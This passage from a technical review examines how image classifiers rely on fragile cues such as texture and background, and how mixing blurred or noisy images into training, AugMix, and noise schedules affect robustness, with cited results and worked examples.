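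Their experiments in other fields suggest that the dominant cue depends heavily on the training data. They tested ResNet-50 on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant the network's accuracy on unaltered images. On everyday photographs, shuffling did the most damage, while smoothing the texture or removing colour did little. Removing colour caused large losses on most of the medical datasets. Smoothing caused large losses on all the aerial and satellite datasets, where texture often defines the category, as with farmland.

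A greyscale conversion that barely affects an ImageNet classifier can make a classifier of tissue samples far less accurate. Texture and colour are "fragile" in the sense that the likely damage would degrade them, but they can still be relevant to the task.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a rule that uses a cue to predict the label. It works well on the training data but fails when the relation between the cue and the label changes, even if the input is free of noise and the cue stays sharp.

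Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give an example using UrbanCars, a set of composite images that each show a city or country car, a background and a second object. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. A convolutional network and a transformer with ordinary training averaged 98.3% accuracy on test images in which both cues matched the car. On the worst combination of car, background and object, they averaged 47.7%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The misleading cues had much the same effect as fixing A at +1.

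Park and colleagues studied how this reliance depends on the cue's reliability during training. Each of their images has an object label y and a texture label t. The two match with probability p, and otherwise the texture comes from a different class. With K equally common classes, the texture carries

I(Y; T) = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

bits of information about the object. The first term is the uncertainty about the object before anyone looks at the texture, and the other two subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With ten classes, the initial uncertainty is 3.32 bits. The texture carries no information at p = 0.10, the chance level, about 1.72 bits at p = 0.75, and all 3.32 bits at p = 1. A texture that is right three times out of four thus carries only about half as much information as one that is always right.

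Park and colleagues tested the models on matched images, which keep the relation between object and texture from training, as well as on conflict images and images with either the texture or the object suppressed.

One study used artificial images with four shapes and four textures, where the shape was the correct answer. When texture strongly predicted shape in training, a small convolutional network scored 89.4% on matched images, where the two cues agreed, and 5.6% on conflict images, where they disagreed. A small transformer scored 100% and 3.8%, so the reliance on texture was not limited to convolutional networks. When the convolutional network trained on random textures first, its accuracy was 81.2% on conflict images and almost unchanged on matched images, at 87.7%.

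In the second study, the networks learned handwritten digits whose strokes had class-specific textures. Each network was pre-trained at a chosen p, then trained further on data in which texture strongly predicted the digit. After one pass through that data, a small convolutional network scored 63.3% on conflict images when pre-trained at p = 0.25, but only 12.5% when pre-trained at p = 0.75. A small attention-based network was more robust, scoring 95.4% at p = 0.25 and 48.0% at p = 1. Cue reliability affected both networks, but the size of the effect depended on architecture.

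### Shortcuts on top of fixed features

The third study and part of the fourth used frozen probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal features of a network whose weights are fixed. They show how easily a classifier can learn a shortcut from features the network already has.

The third study applied probes to textured digits, using ten kinds of features, from raw pixels to large pre-trained networks. As p rose from 0.10 to 1, average accuracy on conflict images fell from 58.9% to 0.5%, while accuracy on matched images rose from 61.7% to 98.7%. Accuracy fell similarly in a four-class version with greyscale textures, so colour did not explain the drop.

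The fourth study used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an artificial texture over each one. The table gives averages over seven kinds of features. For the last row, Park and colleagues also degraded the training input but kept the texture perfectly predictive.

| Training condition | Matched accuracy (%) | Conflict accuracy (%) | Conflict images labelled by texture (%) | Texture-suppressed accuracy (%) |
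|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 4.9 | 65.9 |
| p = 0.25 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 9.9 | 66.1 |
| p = 0.50 | 84.0 | 50.8 | 18.3 | 65.7 |
| p = 0.75 | 91.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 | 62.7 |
| p = 1 | 100.0 | 11.4 | 85.5 | 35.6 |
| p = 1, degraded | 83.6 | 5.6 | 77.3 | 12.9 |

Matched accuracy rises as conflict accuracy falls, so the models that rely most on the shortcut would score best on an ordinary test set. Conflict accuracy falls by 12 points between p = 0.10 and p = 0.75, then by another 33.5 points by p = 1. A likely reason is that a quarter of the training images contradict the texture at p = 0.75, whereas none do at p = 1.

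The last column differs from the two-cue example, where silencing A left the model with all the information in B. Here, removing the texture leaves a probe trained at p = 1 with an accuracy of 35.6%, although probes on the same features reach 65.9% when texture is uninformative. The probe may have learned too little about the object, or it may treat the absence of texture as evidence for particular classes. Either way, removing a cue can reduce accuracy even when nothing misleading replaces it.

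The strength of the overlay changed the accuracies but not their order across values of p. With a faint overlay, conflict accuracy fell from 70.4% at p = 0.10 to 28.2% at p = 1, and with a strong one it fell from 52.0% to 7.8%.

### Degraded images and unreliable cues

Park and colleagues argue that degrading an input is different from making a cue unreliable. A blurred texture can still identify the class every time. If it does, relying on texture works as well during training on blurred images as it does on clean ones.

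In the two-cue example, suppose that a degradation doubles the standard deviation of the noise in both cues. Their variances become 0.04 and 1, and their weights become 25 and 1. This is the same ratio as 100 to 4, so the model gives the same answers. Degraded training data will shift the model's reliance toward B only if the degradation makes A less reliable relative to B.

The last two rows of the table support the argument. The degraded condition gave 5.6% accuracy on conflict images, compared with 11.4% for undegraded images with an equally predictive texture. On the digits, degradation raised accuracy only from 0.5% to 3.8%. Lower overall accuracy does not explain the failure. With features from one large transformer, a probe trained at p = 0.50 had 89.4% matched accuracy and a probe trained on degraded images had almost the same, 89.1%, but on conflict images the p = 0.50 probe scored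 72.5% and the degraded-image probe 3.7%.

Training on degraded images may still be useful. Park and colleagues deliberately kept the texture predictive, whereas sensor noise or heavy blur may destroy fine texture and leave the outline largely intact. Their result suggests that the type of damage matters, since degradation can make training harder without making the shortcut less useful.

In the rest of the fourth study, Park and colleagues trained whole networks on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, each with three random starts. Training at p = 0.10 gave a conflict accuracy of 30.5%, compared with 8.8% at p = 0.75 and zero at p = 1. They then continued training on images with a highly predictive texture. After one pass, the conflict accuracy of the p = 0.10 networks fell to 4.7%, and they chose the texture's class on 82.7% of conflict images. After 48 passes, every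 network chose the texture's class on every conflict image.

This makes the word "early" in the paper's title less important. Some of the benefit of unreliable texture survived one pass of later training on digits, but almost none survived on photographs. Refitting the two-cue model on clean data likewise restores the weights of 100 and 4, regardless of its earlier training. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend keeping the shortcut unreliable throughout fine-tuning.

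The study is a preprint from June 2026, and its evidence is narrow. The networks it trained from start to finish were small by current standards. It used larger networks only as frozen feature extractors, so it does not show how cue reliability would have affected their original training. Its textures were artificial overlays that could be controlled exactly, whereas natural texture is part of an object and often a valid clue to what the object is.

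### How a cue spreads through a network

These experiments all alter an image and record the final answer. Wang and Lu instead traced a cue's influence through a network's layers. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. For each image, they made a copy with the same bird on the opposite type of background and ran both through the same fixed network.

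At a chosen layer, they took the internal values at the background's location in the original run and replaced them with the values from the copy. They then let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If z is the network's score for the class that it originally chose, the effect of the swap is

W = (z_original − z_swapped) / (z_original − z_copy).

A value near 1 means the swap reproduces nearly all of the effect of changing the background in the image, and a value near 0 means it reproduces almost none of it.

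Swaps generally worked in early layers but not in later ones. Wang and Lu call this change "lock-in" and place it where W drops to 0.20 or less for at least three consecutive layers. Across Waterbirds and UrbanCars, they found it in 86–93% of the cases they analysed, typically 57–66% of the way through the network. The cue's effects had usually begun to spread beyond its original location before lock-in. Convolution and attention combine information from different places, so by the later layers the background has also changed the values at the bird's location.

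In their subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, "removed" means that the researchers remove the original background's local traces partway through the network's processing of the image. If someone changes the background in the image itself, nothing of the old one remains, because the network processes each image afresh.

The percentages cover only cases in which changing the cue clearly lowered the network's score, about half of the candidates. For Waterbirds, the swap replaces the background with a conflicting one instead of removing it, although for UrbanCars the researchers did remove the second object completely. Some lock-in follows from the network's design. A standard vision transformer takes its answer from a separate summary token, which the swaps did not replace, so swaps in the final layers were bound to have little effect. Swapping a larger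 area delayed lock-in but did not eliminate it.

A local repair works better if it comes early enough. Wang and Lu trained a small additional network to choose a layer for each image and fill in the values that the main network would have had without the cue. In their main comparison, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 75.8% to 93.8%. Repairing every image at the single best layer gave 91.4%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the same method scored only 85.4% in a separate Waterbirds test with accurate cue locations.

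The repair also requires someone to specify which cue is untrustworthy and where it is in the image. In the separate test, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 70.7% when the marked area missed 40% of the background. Fixing one shortcut can also leave another in place. On UrbanCars, correcting only the networks' reliance on the background raised accuracy on the worst combination from 47.7% to 68.1%, but they then depended slightly more on the second object. Correcting their reliance on the background and then on the object raised that accuracy to 80.1%.

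## Mixing degraded examples into training

Mixture training reduces a model's reliance on a fragile cue by making that cue less reliable during training. In the two-cue example, suppose half of the training examples are clean and half have extra noise with a standard deviation of 1 in cue A. The variance of A is 0.01 in the clean half and 1.01 in the noisy half, which averages 0.51. A linear model fitted by least squares weights each cue by the inverse of its average variance, so the weight on A falls from 100 to about 1.96, while the weight on B stays at 4. The model then classifies 99.8% of clean inputs and 98.3% of degraded inputs correctly, compared with over 99.9% of clean inputs and 85.0% of degraded inputs for the clean-trained weights.

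The same calculation works for any share of degraded examples.

| Share of degraded training examples (%) | Weight on A (weight on B is 4) | Accuracy on clean inputs (%) | Accuracy on degraded inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | over 99.9 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 9.09 | over 99.9 | 91.9 |
| 25 | 3.85 | over 99.9 | 96.4 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 99.8 | 98.3 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99.4 | 98.7 |

Degrading only a tenth of the training examples recovers about half of the avoidable loss. Raising the share of degraded examples from 50% to 100% gains 0.4 points on degraded inputs but loses about 0.5 on clean ones. A model that adjusts its weights to each input could do better. For example, a clean value of A is almost always within 0.3 of +1 or −1, so a reading of 2.5 is almost certainly noisy, and the model could rely on B for that input.

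Mixture training can also help with damage that never occurred in training. If A is stuck at +1, the clean-trained model is right 50% of the time and the half-and-half model about 92%, because A no longer outweighs B. If the extra noise instead affects B and leaves A clean, the clean-trained model still scores over 99.9%, while the half-and-half model drops to about 91%. In this example, training on one kind of damage helps with another kind that affects the same cue, but hurts if the new damage affects the cue that the model has learned to rely on instead.

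### Small noise as a penalty on curvature

Adding a little Gaussian noise to training inputs has an effect that a short derivation can make precise. Let L(x) be the model's loss on one example, the quantity that training reduces, as a function of the input x. Add noise δ that is independent for each input value, with mean 0 and variance σ². For small δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the slope of the loss and H is the input Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input values. Averaging over the noise removes the slope term, because δ is as likely to point one way as the other. The terms that pair two different input values also average to zero, because their noise is independent. What remains is

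E[L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) tr(H).

The trace, tr(H), adds up how sharply the loss curves as each input value changes on its own. A large positive trace means small changes to the pixels raise the loss quickly. Training on noisy inputs therefore resembles training on clean inputs with a penalty on sharp curvature, and it favours models whose loss stays low around each example. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) note in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* that small input noise has long been known to regularise neural networks, meaning it discourages them from fitting the training data too closely.

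The earlier regression example illustrates the penalty. A model that outputs w times the reading has an average squared error of (w − 1)² on clean readings. The second derivative of its loss is 2w², so noise with a variance of 1 adds a penalty of w². The sum (w − 1)² + w² is lowest at w = 0.5, the best slope for noisy readings. If only half of the training readings are noisy, the penalty is half as large and the sum is lowest at w = 2/3. The formula is exact in this case because all derivatives of a linear model's squared error beyond the second are zero.

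For neural networks, the formula holds only when the noise is small enough that the loss follows a simple curve over the distance the noise moves the image. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at sharp bends, and the curvature at the clean image does not reflect a bend a short distance away. The noise that works best in practice is far too strong for the approximation. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got their best results in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* with σ = 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1. This noise moves an image an average straight-line distance of about 135 across all pixels, while a distance of 39 was enough to make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify the median test image.

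Rusak and colleagues also clipped the noisy values back to the range from 0 to 1. A white pixel can then only get darker, so the noise on it no longer averages to zero and the slope term does not disappear. Blur breaks the assumptions even at low severity, because it changes neighbouring pixels together and in a direction that depends on the image.

### Transfer from one degradation to another

Researchers have long disagreed about whether training on one degradation helps with others. The experiments that shaped this dispute date from 2016 to 2020 and used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They are outdated as a guide to the best available systems, but they remain useful because the researchers controlled each network's training data.

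Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, further trained VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained on mostly sharp photographs, for three passes on various mixtures of images. Defocus blur spreads each point into a disc, and the "defocus range" mixture below combined sharp images with images blurred by discs of radius 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixels, in equal shares. The camera-shake mixture was 20% sharp images. The scores are top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct category is among the model's five best guesses.

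| Test images | Original network (%) | Sharp + defocus range (%) | Radius-8 defocus only (%) | Sharp + camera shake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Performance on heavy defocus recovered from 61.0% to 87.0%, which shows that most of the original drop was avoidable and that the architecture could cope with blur. Training on camera shake, which follows irregular paths in many directions, helped with both defocus and straight motion. Training on defocus helped with camera shake but slightly hurt performance on straight motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this is because defocus removes fine detail equally in every direction, while straight motion removes it in only one.

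Two years later, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reported a much more severe failure in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained some networks on a single type of altered image at randomly chosen severities, and each of these networks beat people by a large margin on the alteration it had trained on. In Dodge and Karam's study, people still beat networks with similar extra training.

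The specialists did badly on distortions they hadn't trained on. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount from a fixed range to every pixel. A network trained on uniform noise did no better on salt-and-pepper, although the two look similar to a person. Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks on eight types of alteration each, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper. Both reached high accuracy on the types they had seen but only about 11 to 14% on the missing noise, compared with 6.25% for chance and over 70% for a specialist in that noise. The researchers concluded that training on distorted images alone may not be enough, because nobody can train on every possible distortion.

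Rusak and colleagues disagreed. They continued training a pre-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half of the images in each batch, the small group of examples that the network processes before each update. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Because Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, they also measured accuracy without the three noise types. On the remaining 12 corruptions, it still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Training with speckle noise, which is not among the main 15 corruptions, raised overall accuracy to 46.4%.

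Rusak and colleagues attribute the earlier failure partly to the severity of the noise, which was much stronger in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments. That is plausible, but Rusak and colleagues also started from a trained network, kept half of each batch clean and worked with 1,000 categories. When they trained from scratch with noise, the results were worse.

The two sets of results are also less contradictory than they look. Rusak and colleagues' network gained about 29 to 33 points on each of the three noise types, but an average of only 4.8 on the other corruptions. That average includes gains of 11 points on glass blur and 10 on pixelation, no gain on contrast and a loss of two points on fog. Noise, glass blur and pixelation all damage fine detail, whereas fog and low contrast weaken the whole image. This pattern fits both the two-cue example and Mintun and colleagues' finding that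 training helps most when it resembles the test.

### Mixed blurred and sharp images

Blur is a natural candidate for mixture training because people see so much of it. The edge of the visual field has low resolution, and objects nearer or farther than the point of focus look blurred. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) tested the idea that networks rely too much on fine detail because their training photographs contain almost no blur. They trained eight convolutional networks from scratch on two mixtures of sharp and blurred images and on sharp images alone.

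- In the weak mixture, 69.4% of images were sharp, 21.3% had Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, and the remaining 9.3% had blur of two to five pixels. Jang and Tong estimated these shares from eye-tracking recordings of people doing everyday tasks.
- In the strong mixture, images with blur of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels were equally common, so 80% had some blur. The images were 224 pixels wide.

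Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C (15 standard and four extra). The strong mixture helped with every kind of blur, all four kinds of pixel noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. It did not help with low contrast, snow, frost or fog. Networks trained on the strong mixture chose shape over texture more than 60% of the time on cue-conflict images, still less often than people do. The weak mixture produced only a small shift toward shape. Three vision transformers also became more robust and more shape-biased, so the benefit extended beyond convolutional networks.

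In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) found narrower benefits. They trained AlexNet on 16 categories and blurred a random half of each batch by four pixels. The network became about as robust as people across a wide range of blur, including levels not used in training. A network trained only on blurred images did well only near the blur level used in training. But training on the mixture did not improve accuracy on photographs with alternate squares greyed out, and it raised shape bias only slightly.

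The two studies differ most on shape bias. Jang and Tong's strong mixture contained more blurred images and much heavier blur, so their training favored coarse outlines more strongly. The number of categories may matter too. When Yoshihara and colleagues switched to 1,000 categories, blur training had little effect on shape bias, although the networks could barely classify the conflict images. A network can therefore learn to recognize blurred images without learning to use an object's overall arrangement.

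Yoshihara and colleagues also tested whether robustness carries over to objects that a network has never seen blurred. They kept one category sharp throughout training and blurred half the images in the others. The network then recognised 19% of blurred images from the sharp-only category and 78% of those from the others. When they kept eight categories sharp, the figures were 5% and 87%. Blur had probably become a cue that an image belonged to one of the other categories, since only those appeared blurred in training. Anyone who adds degraded examples should therefore spread them across all the categories.

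Training on noisy images also helps, but only in a limited range of cases. Jang and colleagues measured noise by the share of signal in the image, where 1 is a clean image and 0 is pure noise. With Gaussian noise, eight ordinary networks fell to 50% accuracy at an average signal share of 0.535, while people did so at 0.255. The researchers then trained VGG-19 on 16 categories, using clean images together with two kinds of noisy image at signal shares from 0.2 to 0.99. One kind had Gaussian noise, and the other had noise made by scrambling the structure of an image, which leaves blotches of many sizes. The trained network tolerated more of both than any of the 20 human participants.

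Training on only one of the two noises mainly improved accuracy on that noise. However, Gaussian training carried over well to salt-and-pepper noise, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had reported near-chance results for a similar pair. Training on the blotchy noise improved accuracy on images that kept only fine detail and somewhat reduced it on blurred ones.

Jang and colleagues also collected 102 real photographs of vehicles in rain, snow or fog, and 102 in clear conditions. A network trained on all 1,000 categories with both noises did as well as the ordinary network on the clear photographs and better on the bad-weather photographs, mainly when the weather was moderate or severe. This is rare evidence that training on artificial damage can prepare a network for natural damage, but it covers only eight kinds of vehicle.

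In the newest comparison, *Better Models Through Worse Images*, a 2026 poster at the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting, Parde, Zhao and Tong measured how much blur or noise people could tolerate. Twenty people per condition watched images gradually become clearer until they could name the object. The 800 images came from 16 categories. Parde and colleagues trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on ordinary images or on images degraded by blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, or simulated snow, fog and rain.

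Blur training gave the broadest gains, improving robustness to both blur and noise. Noise training greatly improved robustness to noise and modestly improved robustness to blur. Weather training gave the weakest gains. Networks trained on mild noise did about as badly as those trained on weather, so Parde and colleagues suggest that severity explains the difference. The comparison between noise levels supports this more directly than the comparison between noise and weather, because weather differs from noise in kind as well as strength. The abstract gives no accuracy figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

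These studies also examined where in a network robustness arises. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that after mixture training, a network's internal responses to sharp and blurred copies of an image still differed in the early layers but became similar in the last ones. Jang and colleagues found that noise training changed robustness little in the first few layers but had a growing effect from the fourth onwards. In Yoshihara and colleagues' study, a blur-trained network kept similar responses to sharp and blurred copies throughout its middle layers, which suggests that it used shared features for both rather than splitting into separate networks.

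### AugMix

Instead of choosing one kind of damage, a researcher can train on many different alterations in the hope that the model learns something more general. *AugMix* (2019) is the best-known example. It argues that networks often memorise a fixed set of alterations and then fail on others. Its method builds a new random alteration each time the network sees an image:

1. Choose a few simple operations at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it, or reducing the number of brightness levels (posterising).
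2. Apply them one after another to form a chain, and build several such chains separately from the same original.
3. Average the outputs of the chains pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1. With three chains, the weights might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
4. Blend the result with the original image, again in a random proportion.
5. Repeat the process to get a second altered version, and run the original and both versions through the network.
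6. Train the network to give the right answer for the original and similar answers for all three.

Each extra operation in a chain adds variety but also makes the image less recognisable, until the label may no longer fit. Steps 3 and 4 solve this problem, because averaging several short chains keeps the variety while leaving more of the original image intact.

Step 6 adds a consistency term to the ordinary loss. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the network's predicted probabilities for the three versions and m is their average, the term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

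JS = ⅓ [KL(p₁ ‖ m) + KL(p₂ ‖ m) + KL(p₃ ‖ m)],

where KL(p ‖ m) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ) measures how far p is from m across the possible answers k. The divergence is zero when all three predictions agree. Suppose there are two possible answers and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.8 and 0.4 for the altered versions. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.11. If the last probability were 0.85, it would be about 0.007. The ordinary loss on the original is the same in both cases, so only the consistency term pushes the network to treat the altered versions alike.

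Rusak and colleagues compared a published AugMix network with their own noise-trained one. All the networks below are ResNet-50.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet-C, all 15 types | 39.2 | 49.4 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet-C without noise types | 42.3 | 47.1 | 50.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 41 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 35 |
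| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 54 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 47 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 51 |

AugMix has a broader effect than noise training. It improves on ordinary training in every row of the table, including Gaussian noise. It also does better than noise training on low contrast, even though its ImageNet version leaves out operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness. The comparison does not show that variety is the cause, because AugMix also adds a consistency term and the network's training may have differed in other ways. Some of AugMix's training images may also resemble the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that posterised images look like images with heavy JPEG compression, and Mintun and colleagues found that averaging shifted copies of an image can produce something like motion blur. Among the blur types in the table, AugMix gained the most on motion blur.

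Rusak and colleagues also trained a small second network to generate the noise that most disrupted the classifier, while the classifier learned to resist it. Half of each batch stayed clean, 30% had the latest noise and 20% had noise from earlier in training. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C to 51.1%. With the benchmark's noise corruptions excluded, accuracy rose to 47.7%, only 0.6 points above training with plain Gaussian noise. Without the earlier noise in training, the two scores fell to 48.9% and 46.5%, probably because the classifier forgot noise patterns it no longer trained on.

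### Share, severity and the cost in clean accuracy

Including some clean examples matters more than their exact share. When Vasiljevic and colleagues trained only on heavily defocused images, accuracy on those images was just 1.4 points higher than with the mixture covering a range of blur, but accuracy on sharp images fell from 90.6% to 16.1%. Jang and colleagues also lost accuracy on clean images when they trained at a single noise level, and recovered it by mixing clean images back in.

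Ford and colleagues (2019) trained InceptionV3, a convolutional network, from scratch with noise of varying strength on every image. According to Rusak and colleagues, its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 38.8% to 42.7%, while its clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2%. Rusak and colleagues used the same architecture but started from a trained network and added noise to only half of the images. With σ = 0.4, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 41.6% to 49.5%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 77.2% to 78.1%. The studies differed in both the share of noisy images and the starting point, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

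Degrading half of the training examples is common, but there is little evidence that it works better than degrading, say, 20% or 70%. Yoshihara and colleagues compared 0%, 50% and 100% at the same blur level and found that the mixture beat both extremes, but they did not test other proportions. Jang and Tong's two mixtures had 31% and 80% blurred images, but the second also had heavier blur, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proportion. The toy calculation suggests that accuracy changes slowly near the middle of the range, so the exact proportion may not matter much, though real networks may behave differently.

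Researchers have studied the severity of the degradation more closely. Rusak and colleagues tried several noise levels and found that training clearly worked best near σ = 0.5, both for ResNet-50 and for a small network that reads handwritten digits. Jang and colleagues got the best results with a signal share of 0.2, and at 0.1 their network could no longer learn properly. Parde and colleagues found that mild noise gave little benefit. All three results suggest that the degradation used in training should be strong enough to make the usual cues unreliable, but not so strong that it hides the object.

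Whether severity should vary from image to image is less clear. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) draws a new noise level for each example and, like AugMix, rewards consistent predictions. It argues that a network can memorise a fixed level and then handle other noise badly. Rusak and colleagues got better results on non-noise corruptions with a fixed σ of 0.5 (47.1%) than with a random choice among five levels (45.2%). But the strongest of those five levels was 0.38, so the varied noise was also weaker. Yoshihara and colleagues saw no significant change when they varied blur between 0 and 4 pixels instead of fixing it at 4.

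Training on varied severities is still the safer choice when it isn't known how degraded the inputs will be in use. Vasiljevic and colleagues compared training on a mixture with four blur radii to training on a mixture of only sharp and radius-8 images. The model trained on four radii was only 0.9 points worse on radius-8 defocus, and it was four points better on radius 4.

Mixture training lowered accuracy on clean images by less than half a point in the main classification experiments by Vasiljevic and colleagues and by Rusak and colleagues. The loss can be larger when the task depends on fine detail. When Vasiljevic and colleagues doubled the size of the images, which also enlarged the blur, their network lost almost three points on sharp images. They also tested semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a category and is scored on how well its regions overlap the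 true ones. Mixture training raised the score under heavy defocus from 23.1% to 43.0% but lowered it on sharp images from 70.0% to 68.2%. The remaining gap between sharp and blurred images was much larger than in classification, probably because blur smears the boundaries the network has to find.

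## Noise schedules: clean first, noisy first or alternating

A noise schedule presents clean and degraded examples in a planned order instead of shuffling them together. The clean examples may come before the noisy ones or after them, or the two may alternate in blocks.

### When order can matter

In the two-cue linear model, only the last phase affects the final model if it runs until training converges. Because the two cues carry independent noise, the model's squared loss has a single lowest point on each kind of data, and training reaches it from any starting weights. The model gets 85.0% of degraded inputs right if the last phase is clean, compared with 98.7% if it is degraded, when it also gets 99.4% of clean inputs right. Training on a half-and-half mixture gives 98.3% on degraded inputs and 99.8% on clean ones, so neither order beats it on both.

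Earlier training can still affect the final model if the last phase is too short to undo it. For example, if the model trains fully on degraded data, then switches to clean data but stops halfway between the two sets of least-squares weights, it still gets about 94% of degraded inputs and over 99.9% of clean ones right.

Early data can also affect a neural network even after long training. The network's loss is non-convex, so it can have many separate low points, and the early data can determine which one training reaches. A lasting effect is more likely in a small network, which may have to reuse units that the early data has already shaped.

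The effect of alternating between clean and noisy data depends on the length of each block. When blocks are too short for the weights to move far, the weights stay close to the solution that training on a mixture of the two would reach. If each block runs long enough to converge, the model keeps only what it learned in the last one.

Theory doesn't give a general rule for which order is better. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) studies a simple network that learns to copy the answers of a fixed "teacher" network. Both clean-first and noisy-first training helped in a sizeable range of settings. One suggested reason that noisy-first training helps is that very noisy examples may disrupt learning whenever they appear, so a model can make better use of clean examples if they come last. But noisy-first training was the better order in this model only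 when the training settings were poorly chosen.

### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

Wiemann and colleagues make the most direct case for alternating. Their schedule switches noise on and off between epochs, which are full passes through the training data. If P is the number of clean epochs in each cycle and L the number of noisy ones, the switch at epoch t is

I(t) = 1 if t mod (P + L) ≥ P, and 0 otherwise.

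With P = 10 and L = 5, epochs 0 to 9 are clean, epochs 10 to 14 are noisy, and epoch 15 starts the next clean block.

They also work out what impulse noise does to the loss. If σ is the probability that the noise replaces a pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the approximation behind the Gaussian curvature penalty now gives

E[L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + σ(½ − x)ᵀg + (σ/2) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ(½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²),

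where g is again the slope of the loss and H the input Hessian. The middle term is new. A black pixel can only get lighter and a white one can only get darker, so the noise moves each pixel towards mid-grey on average. Training therefore penalises a loss that rises as the image loses contrast. The last term is a curvature penalty that is twice as strong for black and white pixels as for mid-grey ones.

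Wiemann and colleagues describe the middle term as Jacobian regularisation, a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input. This is only loosely true, because the term becomes negative when lowering the contrast lowers the loss. The formula also leaves out terms that pair different pixels. These terms may not be negligible, because they are proportional to σ², which is 0.42 at the strongest noise level used.

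The formula doesn't explain why alternating should help. Averaged over a training run, I(t) equals the share of noisy epochs, so a random mixture with the same share would have the same average penalty at any given set of weights.

Their other suggested explanation is that noisy epochs move the network out of narrow low points in the loss, while clean epochs keep it from forgetting what accurate data looks like. Replay, in which a model revisits a few examples from earlier tasks, has a similar purpose, and *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that it reduces forgetting. However, mixing clean and noisy examples within each batch would also keep exposing the network to accurate data, and more often.

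Switching to noise can cause a sudden jump in the size of the gradient, the direction and strength of each weight update. Wiemann and colleagues therefore multiply each noisy update by

p = f × (average gradient length in the last clean epoch) / (current gradient length),

with f = 0.4 in their main experiments. If clean gradients had an average length of 2 and a noisy one has a length of 10, p is 0.08 and the noisy gradient shrinks to 0.8, which is 40% of the clean length. This protects clean accuracy at the expense of robustness. With Gaussian noise, removing the scaling lowered the average error on corrupted images from 47.5% to 43.1% but raised clean error from 24.9% to 27.6%.

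### The evidence for alternating

Wiemann and colleagues compared seven noise schedules using WideResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The noise replaced 65% of pixel values.

- clean data only
- noisy data only
- clean, then noisy (their "curriculum")
- noisy, then clean (their "anti-curriculum")
- "golden-sample" training, which starts with the hardest examples
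- noise that steadily decays
- ten clean epochs alternating with five noisy ones

They report that alternating gave the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy test images, but they describe its advantage over noisy-only training as occurring when training stops during a noisy block. The best clean and noisy scores may therefore come from different points in the run, and a user has to choose when to stop.

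The paper's introduction and discussion contradict each other on how the single-switch schedules fail. According to the discussion, noisy-then-clean training loses its robustness late in training, while clean-then-noisy training ends with poor accuracy on clean images. The introduction swaps these two failures. The discussion's version is more plausible because it is what would happen if the last phase had the most influence on the final model. It also fits the alternating run, where accuracy on clean images fell sharply each time noise began.

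The main experiments used one noisy epoch after every five clean ones. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-100-C, a version of CIFAR-100 with the ImageNet-C corruptions applied.

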